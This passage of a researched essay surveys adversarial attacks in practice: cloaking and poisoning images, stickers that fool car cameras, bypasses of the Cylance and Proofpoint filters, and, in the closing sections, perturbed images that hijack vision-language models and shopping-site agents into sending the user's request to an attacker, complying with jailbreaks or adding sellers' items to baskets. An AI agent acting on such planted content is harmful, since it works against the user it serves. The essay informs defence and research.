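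The figure of 100 depends on the size of the experiments. The researchers trained one model from scratch on a million images and updated three others with 100,000 each. For the model trained from scratch, they needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. If that ratio held for a new model trained on 600 million images, including 600,000 related to dogs, an attack on that concept would need about 12,000 poisoned images. A group of artists could produce that many, but one artist probably couldn't.

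Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a deterrent. AI companies can ignore a website's request not to collect its images, and Nightshade would penalize those that do by damaging the models they train on the images. The damage affects everyone who uses those models, including people who never copied anyone's work, so Nightshade fits the idea of a protective attack less well than Fawkes or Glaze. The researchers told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the attack before publishing it.

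### Why the protection doesn't last

A user can't change a cloaked photograph once a tracker has copied it, but the tracker can train a new model at any time. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that this makes lasting protection impossible, because the cloak has to work against every future model. With evasion attacks, by contrast, the company usually has to commit to a model first, and the attacker can then adapt to it.

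Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many defences against adversarial examples, showed two ways for a tracker to defeat Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey. In one, the tracker runs the public tool on other people's photographs and trains its feature extractor to give cloaked and uncloaked pictures of the same person similar features. The cloaks had raised the error rate for protected users from 8% to between 55% and 77%, but after this retraining it was no higher than for anyone else. Another model could tell cloaked photographs from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The researchers warn that the police might take an interest in people who try to hide, in which case using a cloak could be worse than not using one.

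The other way is to wait for better models. Version 1.0 of Fawkes, from April 2021, completely defeated the model it was designed against but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace, but not against a recogniser that the researchers built from OpenAI's image model CLIP. Updating the cloak didn't help people who had used an older version. When half of a user's photographs had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the error rate was only 6%, even on the model that the new cloak could defeat when used alone.

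These tests used tidy collections of celebrity photographs and one protected user at a time, which may have made the tracker's task easier. The argument about who moves first doesn't depend on those details, and it also applies to the altered protest pictures that Albert and colleagues describe. Those pictures are evasion attacks, but they stay online, and the police can run a newer model on them years later.

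The Glaze researchers had reason to hope that artwork would be different, because retraining a generator to ignore the cloaks made its pictures worse, and a poor imitation is of little use to a forger. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, avoided this problem with an easier method. They added random noise to each cloaked work, then ran it through an upscaler, a program that enlarges pictures and had also learned to remove this kind of noise. The Glaze researchers had tested upscaling too, but on compressed images, where it exaggerated the flaws left by compression.

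Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two other tools on work by ten artists. Paid online workers compared imitations made from cleaned-up works with imitations made from works that were never cloaked. Workers would prefer the imitations from cleaned-up works about 50% of the time if cleaning removed all the protection, and almost never if the protection held. The median was above 40% for all three tools. Even without cleaning, workers preferred 30% of the imitations made from Glazed works, apparently because the researchers used a slightly different fine-tuning program from the one in Glaze's own evaluation.

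The workers were not artists, who might have noticed more differences. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. But ordinary viewers' opinions matter, because an artist loses income if customers accept the imitation.

The researchers told the tools' developers about the attacks before publishing, and a new version of Glaze resisted those attacks. Works that artists had already posted still had the old cloaks.

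Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built *LightShed*, a tool that removes cloaks. According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, LightShed detects whether an image has a known kind of protection, learns from public examples what the perturbation looks like, and then removes it. It detected images protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy.

This undermines one of the arguments for Nightshade. Shan and colleagues had said that companies able to detect poisoned images would still have to leave them out of training, which is what the artists wanted. A company that can remove the poison can use the image anyway. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that existing models that redraw a picture can defeat protective perturbations, so no specialised tool is needed, and predicts that the threat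 will grow as these models improve.

Breaking a cloak can hurt the people who rely on it. Glaze had many users, unlike the academic defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and had been downloaded more than 740,000 times by June 2023. Hönig and colleagues reply that their methods used techniques older than the tools, so forgers could already have been using them. They add that a false sense of security might lead artists to post work they would otherwise keep offline. These are good reasons to warn artists, but weaker reasons to distribute a finished removal program. The LightShed project shares its code only on request and for research.

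Temporary protection may still have some value. A face cloak would have to last for many years, because a model trained on photographs of someone aged 20 can recognise them at 30. Artistic styles change faster than faces. More than 81% of the artists in the Glaze survey said their style had changed during their career, and half of those were less worried about theft of their old style. Shan and colleagues told users that Glaze was not a permanent solution. But Hönig and colleagues' methods were available from the start, so artists can't count on even a short period of safety.

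### Protesters, fraudsters and bystanders

Shan and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could use Fawkes to hide from agencies that rely on services like Clearview. A fraudster could cloak his social media photographs for the same reason as a protester, and the software would work the same way for both. The method is therefore dual-use, even though a good motive can justify one person's use of it.

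The Fawkes paper predicts that cloaking photographs will have less effect on the police and other agencies with legal access to photographs of faces. That eases the worry that criminals will use it to evade the police, but it also weakens the case that it protects protesters. A government that holds everyone's passport photograph has no need to collect pictures from the web, and a single uncloaked picture may be enough to identify someone. Fawkes is therefore more useful against private companies than against the kind of government that worries Albert and colleagues most.

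A cloak can also harm a bystander. In the example with two features, the model matched Alice to Ben. If the police trust that result, they may question Ben about a protest or a robbery he wasn't at. Making the model return no match would be safer for him, but that could alert trackers, and Fawkes is designed to mislead them without their noticing.

Albert and colleagues' argument is therefore more useful for judging a particular deployment than for judging a paper. Someone who knows that a government wants to harden its cameras against protesters can say who would suffer, but a paper on a general method will reach protesters, fraudsters and governments. Still, a reviewer who follows Brundage and colleagues' proposal for risk assessment before publication could ask who would suffer from a defence. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues follow the usual terminology, in which the person who cloaks a photograph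 is the attacker and the company that collects it is the defender. A program that strips cloaks is then a defence, and a reviewer who looked only at attacks would miss it.

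## Whether the attacks work on cameras in the physical world

Most of the attacks described so far alter a digital file that goes straight to a model. To fool a car or a security camera, an attacker has to alter a real object, and doesn't choose the distance, angle or lighting when the camera photographs it. If attacks rarely work under these conditions, publishing them does less harm than supporters of prior review fear. Researchers have shown several times that such attacks can work in tests, but they have tried few of them on products that people own.

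### Why digital perturbations fail on real objects

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes four obstacles for the attacker. The camera's distance and angle to a road sign change as the car approaches, and the light may change too. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background, whereas digital attacks often spread the perturbation over the whole image. The camera may not register very faint changes. Printers also get some colours wrong and can't produce others at all.

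A small camera movement can undo the attack on the linear cat classifier described earlier. The attack lowered the score by 3 because it chose the direction of each change according to the sign of that pixel's weight. Suppose the camera moves just enough to shift every change onto the neighbouring pixel, whose weight has an unrelated sign. The changes now nearly cancel, as random noise did, and the classifier recognises the cat again.

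In 2016 Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed adversarial examples on paper, photographed them with a phone, and found that some still fooled a deep network. But they had also printed QR codes around each picture, which software used to straighten, crop and resize the photograph until it lined up with the original. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites other experiments in which minor changes of viewpoint often made standard adversarial examples harmless.

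### Optimising over many views

The remedy that Athalye and colleagues propose is to include these changes in the calculation. Instead of looking for an image that fools the model once, the attacker looks for one that fools it on average over many simulated views:

maximise over x' the average over t of [ log P(l | t(x')) − λ · d(t(x'), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original image, x' the altered one and l the wrong label the attacker wants. Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or camera noise. P(l | t(x')) is the probability the model gives to the wrong label after that transformation. The function d measures how different the two versions look, and λ sets how heavily the attacker penalises visible differences.

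At each step, the program draws a batch of random transformations, calculates the gradient for each resulting view, averages the gradients and changes the image slightly in that direction. This form of projected gradient descent is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later used it to break defences that alter images at random.

Fooling the cat classifier from more than one camera position requires larger changes to the pixels. Suppose the camera can be in either of the two positions above, and the photograph scores 2 in both. About 500 pixels have weights of the same sign in both positions, so changing them by 0.03 lowers both scores by 1.5, to 0.5. Changing any of the other 500 helps in one position and hurts in the other, so the attacker leaves them alone. To reach −1, the attacker has to double the changes to 0.06. Athalye and colleagues also found in their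 experiments that a wider range of views generally required a larger perturbation.

For a solid object, the attacker controls only the surface colours. In a given position and light, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of the colours at points on the surface, plus a constant, so a program can calculate how a change of colour would affect every view. Athalye and colleagues used this to design colours that would make a classifier label a toy turtle a rifle and a baseball an espresso. They chose both labels at random, printed the objects on a commercial 3D colour printer, and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it.

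| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. On the altered prints, many of its other mistakes were close to the intended one, such as calling the turtle a revolver or a holster.

This result shows that changes in angle and light do not protect a classifier by themselves. However, the researchers had the weights of their target, the public image classifier Inception v3. They also made the objects from scratch, while someone attacking a car has to work with a sign already on the street.

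### Patches and eyeglass frames

A patch spares the attacker from designing a new perturbation for each object. Tom Brown, Gilmer and three colleagues described the method in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). The attacker may change every pixel inside a small area as much as they like, but nothing outside it. To find a patch p that works in any scene, they average over scenes as well as views:

maximise over p the average over x and t of log P(l | A(p, x, t))

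A(p, x, t) is the scene x with the patch p pasted in at a random position, size and rotation t. There is no penalty for visible differences, so the patch looks like a brightly patterned sticker. In the best-known demonstration, the researchers put a printed sticker on a table, and the classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The researchers point out that someone could share a finished patch online for others to print. They could use it without knowing the scene in advance. However, a patch that works on a public classifier may fail on a commercial one.

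*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera itself, which leaves the object untouched but requires access to the camera.

Before patches, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). They collected portrait photographs of the wearer and looked for one frame pattern that would make the system mistake the wearer for a chosen person in all of them. The pattern worked on a system that was state of the art at the time.

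Because printers can't produce every colour, their method also gives each colour in the pattern a score, which is the product of its distances from all the colours the printer can produce. A printable colour scores zero because one of those distances is zero. The attack keeps the sum of the scores low while searching for a pattern that fools the system. Eykholt and colleagues later used the same score for road signs.

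The wearers faced the camera from a single viewpoint, with the light and distance held steady, and each pair of frames worked only for the face it was made for. An automatic passport gate offers similar conditions, because people stand in a marked place and look straight ahead. Street cameras don't offer these conditions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such glasses would hide a passer-by.

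### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on a real road sign as a car drove towards it. They photographed signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added simulated changes to the photographs. Their program first searched the whole surface of a stop sign for the places where a change had the most effect, then concentrated the perturbation there, inside shapes that drivers might take for graffiti. The researchers printed the result, cut it out and stuck it to a full-size sign.

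They tested it on two classifiers they had trained, one mainly on American road signs and one mainly on German ones. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by tests, they fixed a phone to a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, and drove towards it on a straight road at up to 20 miles per hour. They ran the classifier on every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen, which was a speed limit of 45 for the American model and 80 for the German one.

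| Classifier | Alteration | Standing tests | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Poster covering the whole sign, with faint changes | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Stickers spelling "love" and "hate" | 67% | not reported |
| American signs | Black and white rectangles | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs | Black and white rectangles | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates are high for such a simple alteration, which is why the stickered stop sign became the standard example of the danger. But the researchers had the classifiers' weights, and they describe attacking a classifier without its weights as an open question. They also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped the pictures partly at random instead, the rectangles produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on the American model and 60% on the German one.

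The cropping matters because a car has to find a sign before it can classify it. It does this with a detector, a model that searches the whole scene and considers many overlapping regions. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), by Jiajun Lu and colleagues, reported that the altered signs did not fool two common detectors. But within months, Eykholt's team had extended the method to a detector called YOLO, and Lu's group had made stop signs that a detector missed.

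*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) looks for one position where a plain black or white sticker will disrupt the reading of many signs, so an attacker would not need a separate design for each.

### Tests on Tesla cars

Carmakers don't publish the weights of their machine learning models, and their software does more than label a single picture. Two companies have published well-known tests on Tesla cars. The academic paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, and reports that its printed signs consistently fooled the system in real driving.

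Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks on lane detection in a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The first was meant to make the car miss a lane marking. The researchers had already broken into the car's computer, so they could feed it altered images and read what it detected. They found patches that stopped the car from detecting the marking, then copied them onto a real road. The smallest version that worked was so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice it, and they concluded that the lane detection was robust.

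The second attack made the car detect a lane that wasn't there. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained its model to recognise broken and half-hidden markings, and that the model might therefore detect a lane from very little marking. They put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. While steering itself, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. This attack doesn't require anyone to break into the car, but the researchers don't report its success rate or how many times they tried it.

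Tesla did not dispute the finding. It called the attack "not a real-world concern", because a driver can take over at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports that Tesla also judged the work ineligible for its reward scheme for security flaws, but praised the skill involved. Tesla's argument depends on an attentive driver, so it would not apply to a car with nobody at the wheel.

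Academic researchers later reported similar results. *Too Good to Be Safe* describes experiments on a Model S in which unobtrusive marks on the road created a false lane. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models* found that an attacker could mislead several research models just by drawing a white line on the road. A painted line might also mislead a human driver, and painting one takes no machine learning. These results support the sceptics' point that simple sabotage is often enough, though they also show that the models are easy to fool.

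The security company McAfee reached its result by simplifying a more technical attack. For *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), its researchers first calculated stickers that made their own webcam-based classifier misread a 35 mph speed limit sign. They then tried the stickers on a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both of which used a Mobileye camera system with the EyeQ3 chip. The cars read the sign as 85. The researchers removed stickers one at a time to see when the error would stop, and it still occurred when they were down to a two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

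On these cars, a driver could set the cruise control to the speed limit that the camera had read. With the altered sign beside the road, the car began to accelerate towards 85 miles per hour. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both models sped up by that amount, but McAfee writes that its driver braked well before the car reached 85. The car accelerated only if the driver switched on the cruise control by double-tapping its lever.

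McAfee told Tesla about the problem in September 2019 and Mobileye in October, and published its findings in February 2020. Neither company announced a plan to fix the existing system. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reports that Tesla said it would not fix hardware problems on that generation of cars. Mobileye replied that the tape could fool a person too, and that it had designed the camera to assist drivers, not replace them. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports that Mobileye added that self-driving cars would also check signs against maps and other data.

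Mobileye's first point raises the question of whether the altered sign counts as an adversarial example. If the tape really turns the 3 into an 8, the correct label has changed and the camera has made no mistake. McAfee says many people who saw the sign didn't notice any alteration, which suggests most of them still read it as 35. Even so, the final attack needed no gradient, and someone who had never read a paper on adversarial examples could have thought of it.

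Coordinated disclosure did less here than it would for an ordinary software flaw. The makers had several months' notice, but the affected cars stayed on the road with the same camera. McAfee could not fool Mobileye's latest camera in a 2020 vehicle, though it calls this test very limited. Newer Teslas had no Mobileye camera and did not seem to read speed-limit signs.

### A test of four recent cars

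Each of these studies tested cars from a single maker, sometimes unnamed, so they can't show how common the weakness is. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in 2025 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading security conference. They list six earlier studies that had hidden or faked road signs with stickers or posters. Four had tested only research models, and the other two had tested one car each.

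They borrowed or rented four cars of different makes from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two could recognise stop signs, three could recognise speed limits, and one of the four could do both. They chose the three published attacks that had seemed most likely to work on an unfamiliar system. One came from Eykholt's team and the others from groups led by Yue Zhao and Wei Jia. All three aimed to hide a sign rather than change its meaning.

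None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks from the papers and from conversations with the people who wrote them. They calculated each attack on two public detectors and printed the resulting stickers. On sunny afternoons, they drove each car past the signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. Three attacks, two detectors and five combinations of car and sign made 30 tests, and they ran each test three times.

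| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Tests on cars that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's team | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao's team | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia's team | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful attacks hid stop signs from the same car, and each worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published record failed every time, although Jia's team had reported success on an unnamed commercial car.

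This is better evidence about products than any earlier study offers, but each result comes from very few runs. An attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight, so some of the 28 failures could be attacks that sometimes work. Wang and colleagues reply that the camera sees the sign many times in each run, which makes repeated failure by chance less likely. More runs would have taken so long that the light would have changed.

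They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only four of those brands, and only one model from each. A brand may use different cameras in different models, so the true share could be much smaller.

Wang and colleagues informed all four manufacturers. Under an agreement with them, the paper lists five possible models but doesn't say which four the team tested or which one was vulnerable. The agreement makes it harder for an attacker to choose a target, but it leaves owners of the vulnerable model unaware of the problem.

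### How a car's memory affects an attack

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the explanation was how cars store the signs they detect. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, because they kept it in memory until they had passed its location, however long that took.

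To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera could recognise it. To make the car see a false sign, an attack has to work only once. Suppose there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at them with probabilities f₁ to fₘ. The chances of success over the whole approach are then

hiding a real sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

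The number of moments is m = d/(v·t), where d is the distance at which the car can first recognise the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store what it has seen. The results below assume five moments with the same success rate at each.

| Success rate at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Making a false sign appear |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | over 99.9% |
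| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

Earlier papers usually averaged the success rate over all distances, which obscures this difference. Wang and colleagues used their formulas to recalculate the success of the three hiding attacks on research models. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the average success rate of the attack from Eykholt's team fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, largely because it hid the sign only 10% of the time at distances of 5 to 10 metres. When the three attacks were tried on models they had not been made for, their average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. In the same kind of test, Zhao's method for making a false stop sign appear succeeded 64.2% of the time.

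The formula for hiding attacks probably makes them look weaker than they are. It treats the moments as independent, but a sticker that fools a camera at 20 metres is more likely than usual to fool it at 19. This matters most when t is short. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t down to a twentieth of a second, which at 30 miles per hour gives about 45 moments in the last 30 metres.

The formula also counts the attack as a failure if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers the last ten metres in about three quarters of a second, so if it first recognises a stop sign at that distance, it cannot stop at the sign, even though the attack has failed by this definition.

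Memory can't explain all of the results on the four cars. The vulnerable car had a memory for signs, and the only car without one resisted every attack. The attacks on that car must have failed for another reason, most likely that adversarial examples made for public detectors don't transfer well to that manufacturer's model. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor.

Their 6.67% success rate is for hiding attacks, which memory makes harder. They did not test false signs on the four cars, or alterations like McAfee's that change what a sign says. According to their analysis, false signs should be easier, so the 6.67% figure is a poor guide to the risk from physical attacks in general.

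### Misuse and military deception

None of these vehicle studies describes an attack by anyone other than researchers. Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee team, told Beene that attackers would probably not use the method until cars drove themselves completely. In its 2019 reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by the research in the lab's report. Tesla has an interest in saying that its customers are safe, and it might not recognise an attack. A car that misses a sign because of a sticker leaves much the same record as one that misses it because of dirt, and the attacker can peel the sticker off afterwards.

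Armies have a clearer motive than criminals, because they already spend heavily on hiding equipment from cameras. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on top of Russian bombers at the Engels air base, and a NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably there to protect the aircraft against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another possible reason. She said that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the plane.

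If that was the purpose, the tyres were adversarial examples in the broad sense, and the military was using the same weakness that Eykholt and colleagues exploited with stickers. They would also be another attack that required no gradient calculation, since anyone can lay out tyres by hand. The images confirm that the tyres were there, and Moore's remark supports the idea that tyres can confuse software, but neither shows that they ever caused a weapon to miss.

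## Whether the attacks work on software filters and AI agents

Criminals try to get past spam and malware filters every day, while few people have a reason to attack a road sign. Criminals also send their files and emails straight to the filter, so they avoid the distance, lighting and printing problems that hinder attacks on cameras. AI agents, which read web pages or screens and then act for a user, also take in strangers' content directly.

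### Why malware is harder to alter than an image

An attacker can slightly change any pixel of a photograph and still have a photograph, but changing a single byte of a program may make it crash or do something else. The bytes encode instructions, and raising one of them by 1 may produce a different instruction. An altered malicious file has to get past the detector and still run as its maker intended.

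The gradient is also less useful because many detectors first convert a file into a list of features, such as how many sections it has or whether it contains a particular piece of text. An attacker with the detector's weights can calculate which features to change, but then has to build a working program with the new features. Adding text is much easier than reducing the number of sections, which Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) gives as an example of a difficult change because each program needs different work.

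The attacker doesn't have to keep the changes small, though, since nobody looks at a program's bytes as they would a picture. The simplest approach is to leave the harmful code alone and add harmless content, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files. Enough of it can outweigh the suspicious features, as innocent words did in early spam filters.

A designer could prevent this by building the detector so that added content never makes a file look safer. But the detector could then no longer use the usual contents of legitimate software as evidence that a file is safe, so it would probably block more legitimate software by mistake.

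### The Cylance bypass

Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, found a weakness of this kind in a commercial product. CylancePROTECT, made by a company BlackBerry owned, used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. Customers ran it on their own computers, so Skylight's Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini could take a copy apart. The product scored each program from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless) and could record the score in a log.

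Ashkenazy and Zini found that certain text from harmless software had far too much influence on the score. When they added such text to a version of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to 999. They did not calculate a gradient, and they wrote that they were not AI experts. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the project, including the blog post, took about a week.

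Estimates of the method's success rate differ. Skylight reported that it worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice about the flaw, gives a reported rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even a 50% success rate is serious, because an attacker with a copy of the product can check each altered file before using it. According to the notice, unsophisticated attackers could apply the method to any program they had.

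Apruzzese and colleagues described the classifier in Facebook's spam system as only one of several layers. Skylight ran its altered programs on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped them. Ashkenazy thought that products from Symantec and Trend Micro relied too little on machine learning to face the same risk. He and Zini recommended combining machine learning with older detection techniques, and the CERT Coordination Center gave makers of security products the same advice.

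Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without telling Cylance first. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and Zini "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability, rather a passive bypass". He said they wanted to test the idea of relying on AI alone, and that Cylance just happened to be the test subject. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, pointed out that most researchers who follow responsible disclosure notify the company before publishing, and asked how much credibility Skylight had lost through the publicity. But the original post left out the text that made the method work, and Skylight gave Cylance the technical details after publishing.

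Cylance announced a fix on 21 July and sent it to customers automatically. The fix added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance described the flaw as fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop attacks using the text Skylight had used, but thought attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features. It based this on successful attacks on similar neural networks in fields such as face recognition, not on a test of the patched product.

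On 7 September, Skylight published the missing text while reporting that the home edition was still vulnerable and that it had been unable to check the business edition. Publishing the text is harder to justify than the July post, which had already warned customers of a serious weakness. The text added little to that warning, but it spared an attacker most of a week's expert work. The bypass also fits Scharre's criterion for suppressing a finding, since it took skill to discover and almost none to copy.

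### The Proofpoint email filter

An attacker can also work from a product's output, without taking the product apart. Proofpoint Email Protection put its scores in email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, someone who collected these scores could build a copy of the classifier and use it to learn how to write malicious emails that score better.

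Papernot and colleagues had used the same kind of substitute model to attack Amazon and Google digit classifiers, but they had commissioned those classifiers themselves. Proofpoint's product protected real mailboxes, and it made the attack easier by revealing scores. A score shows how far an input is from the threshold as well as which side it falls on, so each email gives the attacker more information than a label alone would, and a good substitute should need fewer emails. Skylight had similarly benefited from Cylance's log.

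Researchers presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019, and the official CVE entry followed on 30 March 2020. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) points out that the engine detects spam and that customers commonly use it with another scoring service. It also offers steps customers can take to reduce the risk.

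Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the flaw, but the second service matters because an email that scores well with one engine may still fail the other. The official description supports the claim that outsiders could copy a commercial filter, but it gives no success rate, so it is little help in estimating how many malicious emails they could have delivered.

Language models may be making this kind of analysis easier. *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026), from the security firm SpecterOps, describes how they are changing the work of red teams, which test organisations' security by attacking them with permission. Red teams have long kept their methods for getting past security products private, and SpecterOps predicts that such methods will soon become very public. These products combine many kinds of detection, so this is not direct evidence about machine learning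 filters. However, much of Skylight's work was reading another company's code, and language models can help with that.

### From a wrong label to an unwanted action

A malware filter gives one of two answers, so the most an attacker can do is change one into the other. A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and replies in text, which gives an attacker far more outputs to choose from. The model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the attacker wants a reply y made up of k tokens, the probability of getting exactly that reply is

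P(y) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability of the right token when all the earlier ones are already in place. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the whole product as large as possible:

minimise over δ the average over c of [ −log P(y | x + δ, c) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here x is the original image, δ the perturbation and c the user's request. The attacker can't know the request in advance, so the program averages over many of them, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over camera positions. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token. The program then changes the image by projected gradient descent, as in an attack on a classifier.

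A person reads a chatbot's reply and may notice that something is wrong. An agent's reply goes to another program, which looks for commands in a fixed format, such as a mouse click or an email to send, and carries them out. If the output y is a valid command, the agent executes it with whatever access the user has given it. A wrong output can therefore cause the agent to send a file or buy a product before anyone has read the output.

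### Image hijacks

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested four attacks of this kind on LLaVA, an openly available model that combines an image encoder with the language model LLaMA-2. The first was meant to make the model reply with a fixed sentence directing the user to a malicious website, whatever the user had asked. The second was meant to make it write a command that would email the user's request to the attacker. The third was a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. The fourth was meant to make the model answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

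The table shows how often the first three succeeded on requests that the researchers had not used to make the images.

| Budget ε | Chosen sentence | Email command | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% |

These tests are strict because the sentence had to match exactly, and the email command had to be valid and contain the user's whole request. At 8/255, the budget that RobustBench uses for small photographs, the model still wrote the chosen sentence almost every time. Each of these two attacks took at most 12 hours on one graphics processor.

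An attacker may control only part of what the model receives, such as one picture on a web page. A patch of 60 by 60 pixels in a fixed position, covering 7% of the image, produced the chosen sentence 95% of the time. If the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half of the image to be as effective. These movable patches still worked after heavy JPEG compression and added noise, two simple defences.

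The assistant that would have sent the emails was hypothetical. The experiment shows that an image can control the text a model produces, but the model would send a real email only if a developer had connected it to an email account and let it send messages without further checks.

### Agents on shopping sites

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) attacked complete agents. They wrote 200 tasks for a test environment with a classifieds site, a shop and a forum. In each task, the agent works for an honest user. The attacker is another user of the site, such as a seller, who can alter only one of their own images or pieces of text. The attacker might want the agent to misreport a product's colour or put the seller's product in the user's basket.

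The attacker could change each pixel of the image by up to 16 of 256 brightness steps, and the image filled less than 5% of the page. Some agents use a captioner, a smaller model that describes each picture in words for the main model. Because developers often choose an open model for this job, Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the captioner's weights. For agents without an open captioner, they made the images using four versions of the public model CLIP and relied on transfer. The results with GPT-4o as the main model were as follows.

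| What the attacker altered | How the agent read the image | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Directly from the page | 40% |
| Image, using the captioner's weights | Through an open captioner | 31% |
| Image, without any of the agent's weights | Through captions by GPT-4o itself | 19% |
| Image, without any of the agent's weights | Directly from the page | 10% |

The attack on the captioner put the attacker's message into 92% of the captions. GPT-4o then acted on the message in about a third of the tasks, while the older GPT-4V did so in 67%. Wu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. The perturbed image only has to fool the captioner, a weaker model that passes the message to the main model as ordinary text.

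These rates apply once the agent has reached the altered item, because the researchers started every task on the page that contained it. They also chose only tasks that an agent could complete without an attack. A seller on a real site would have to wait for an agent to visit the page, so the attack would affect a smaller share of all agents.

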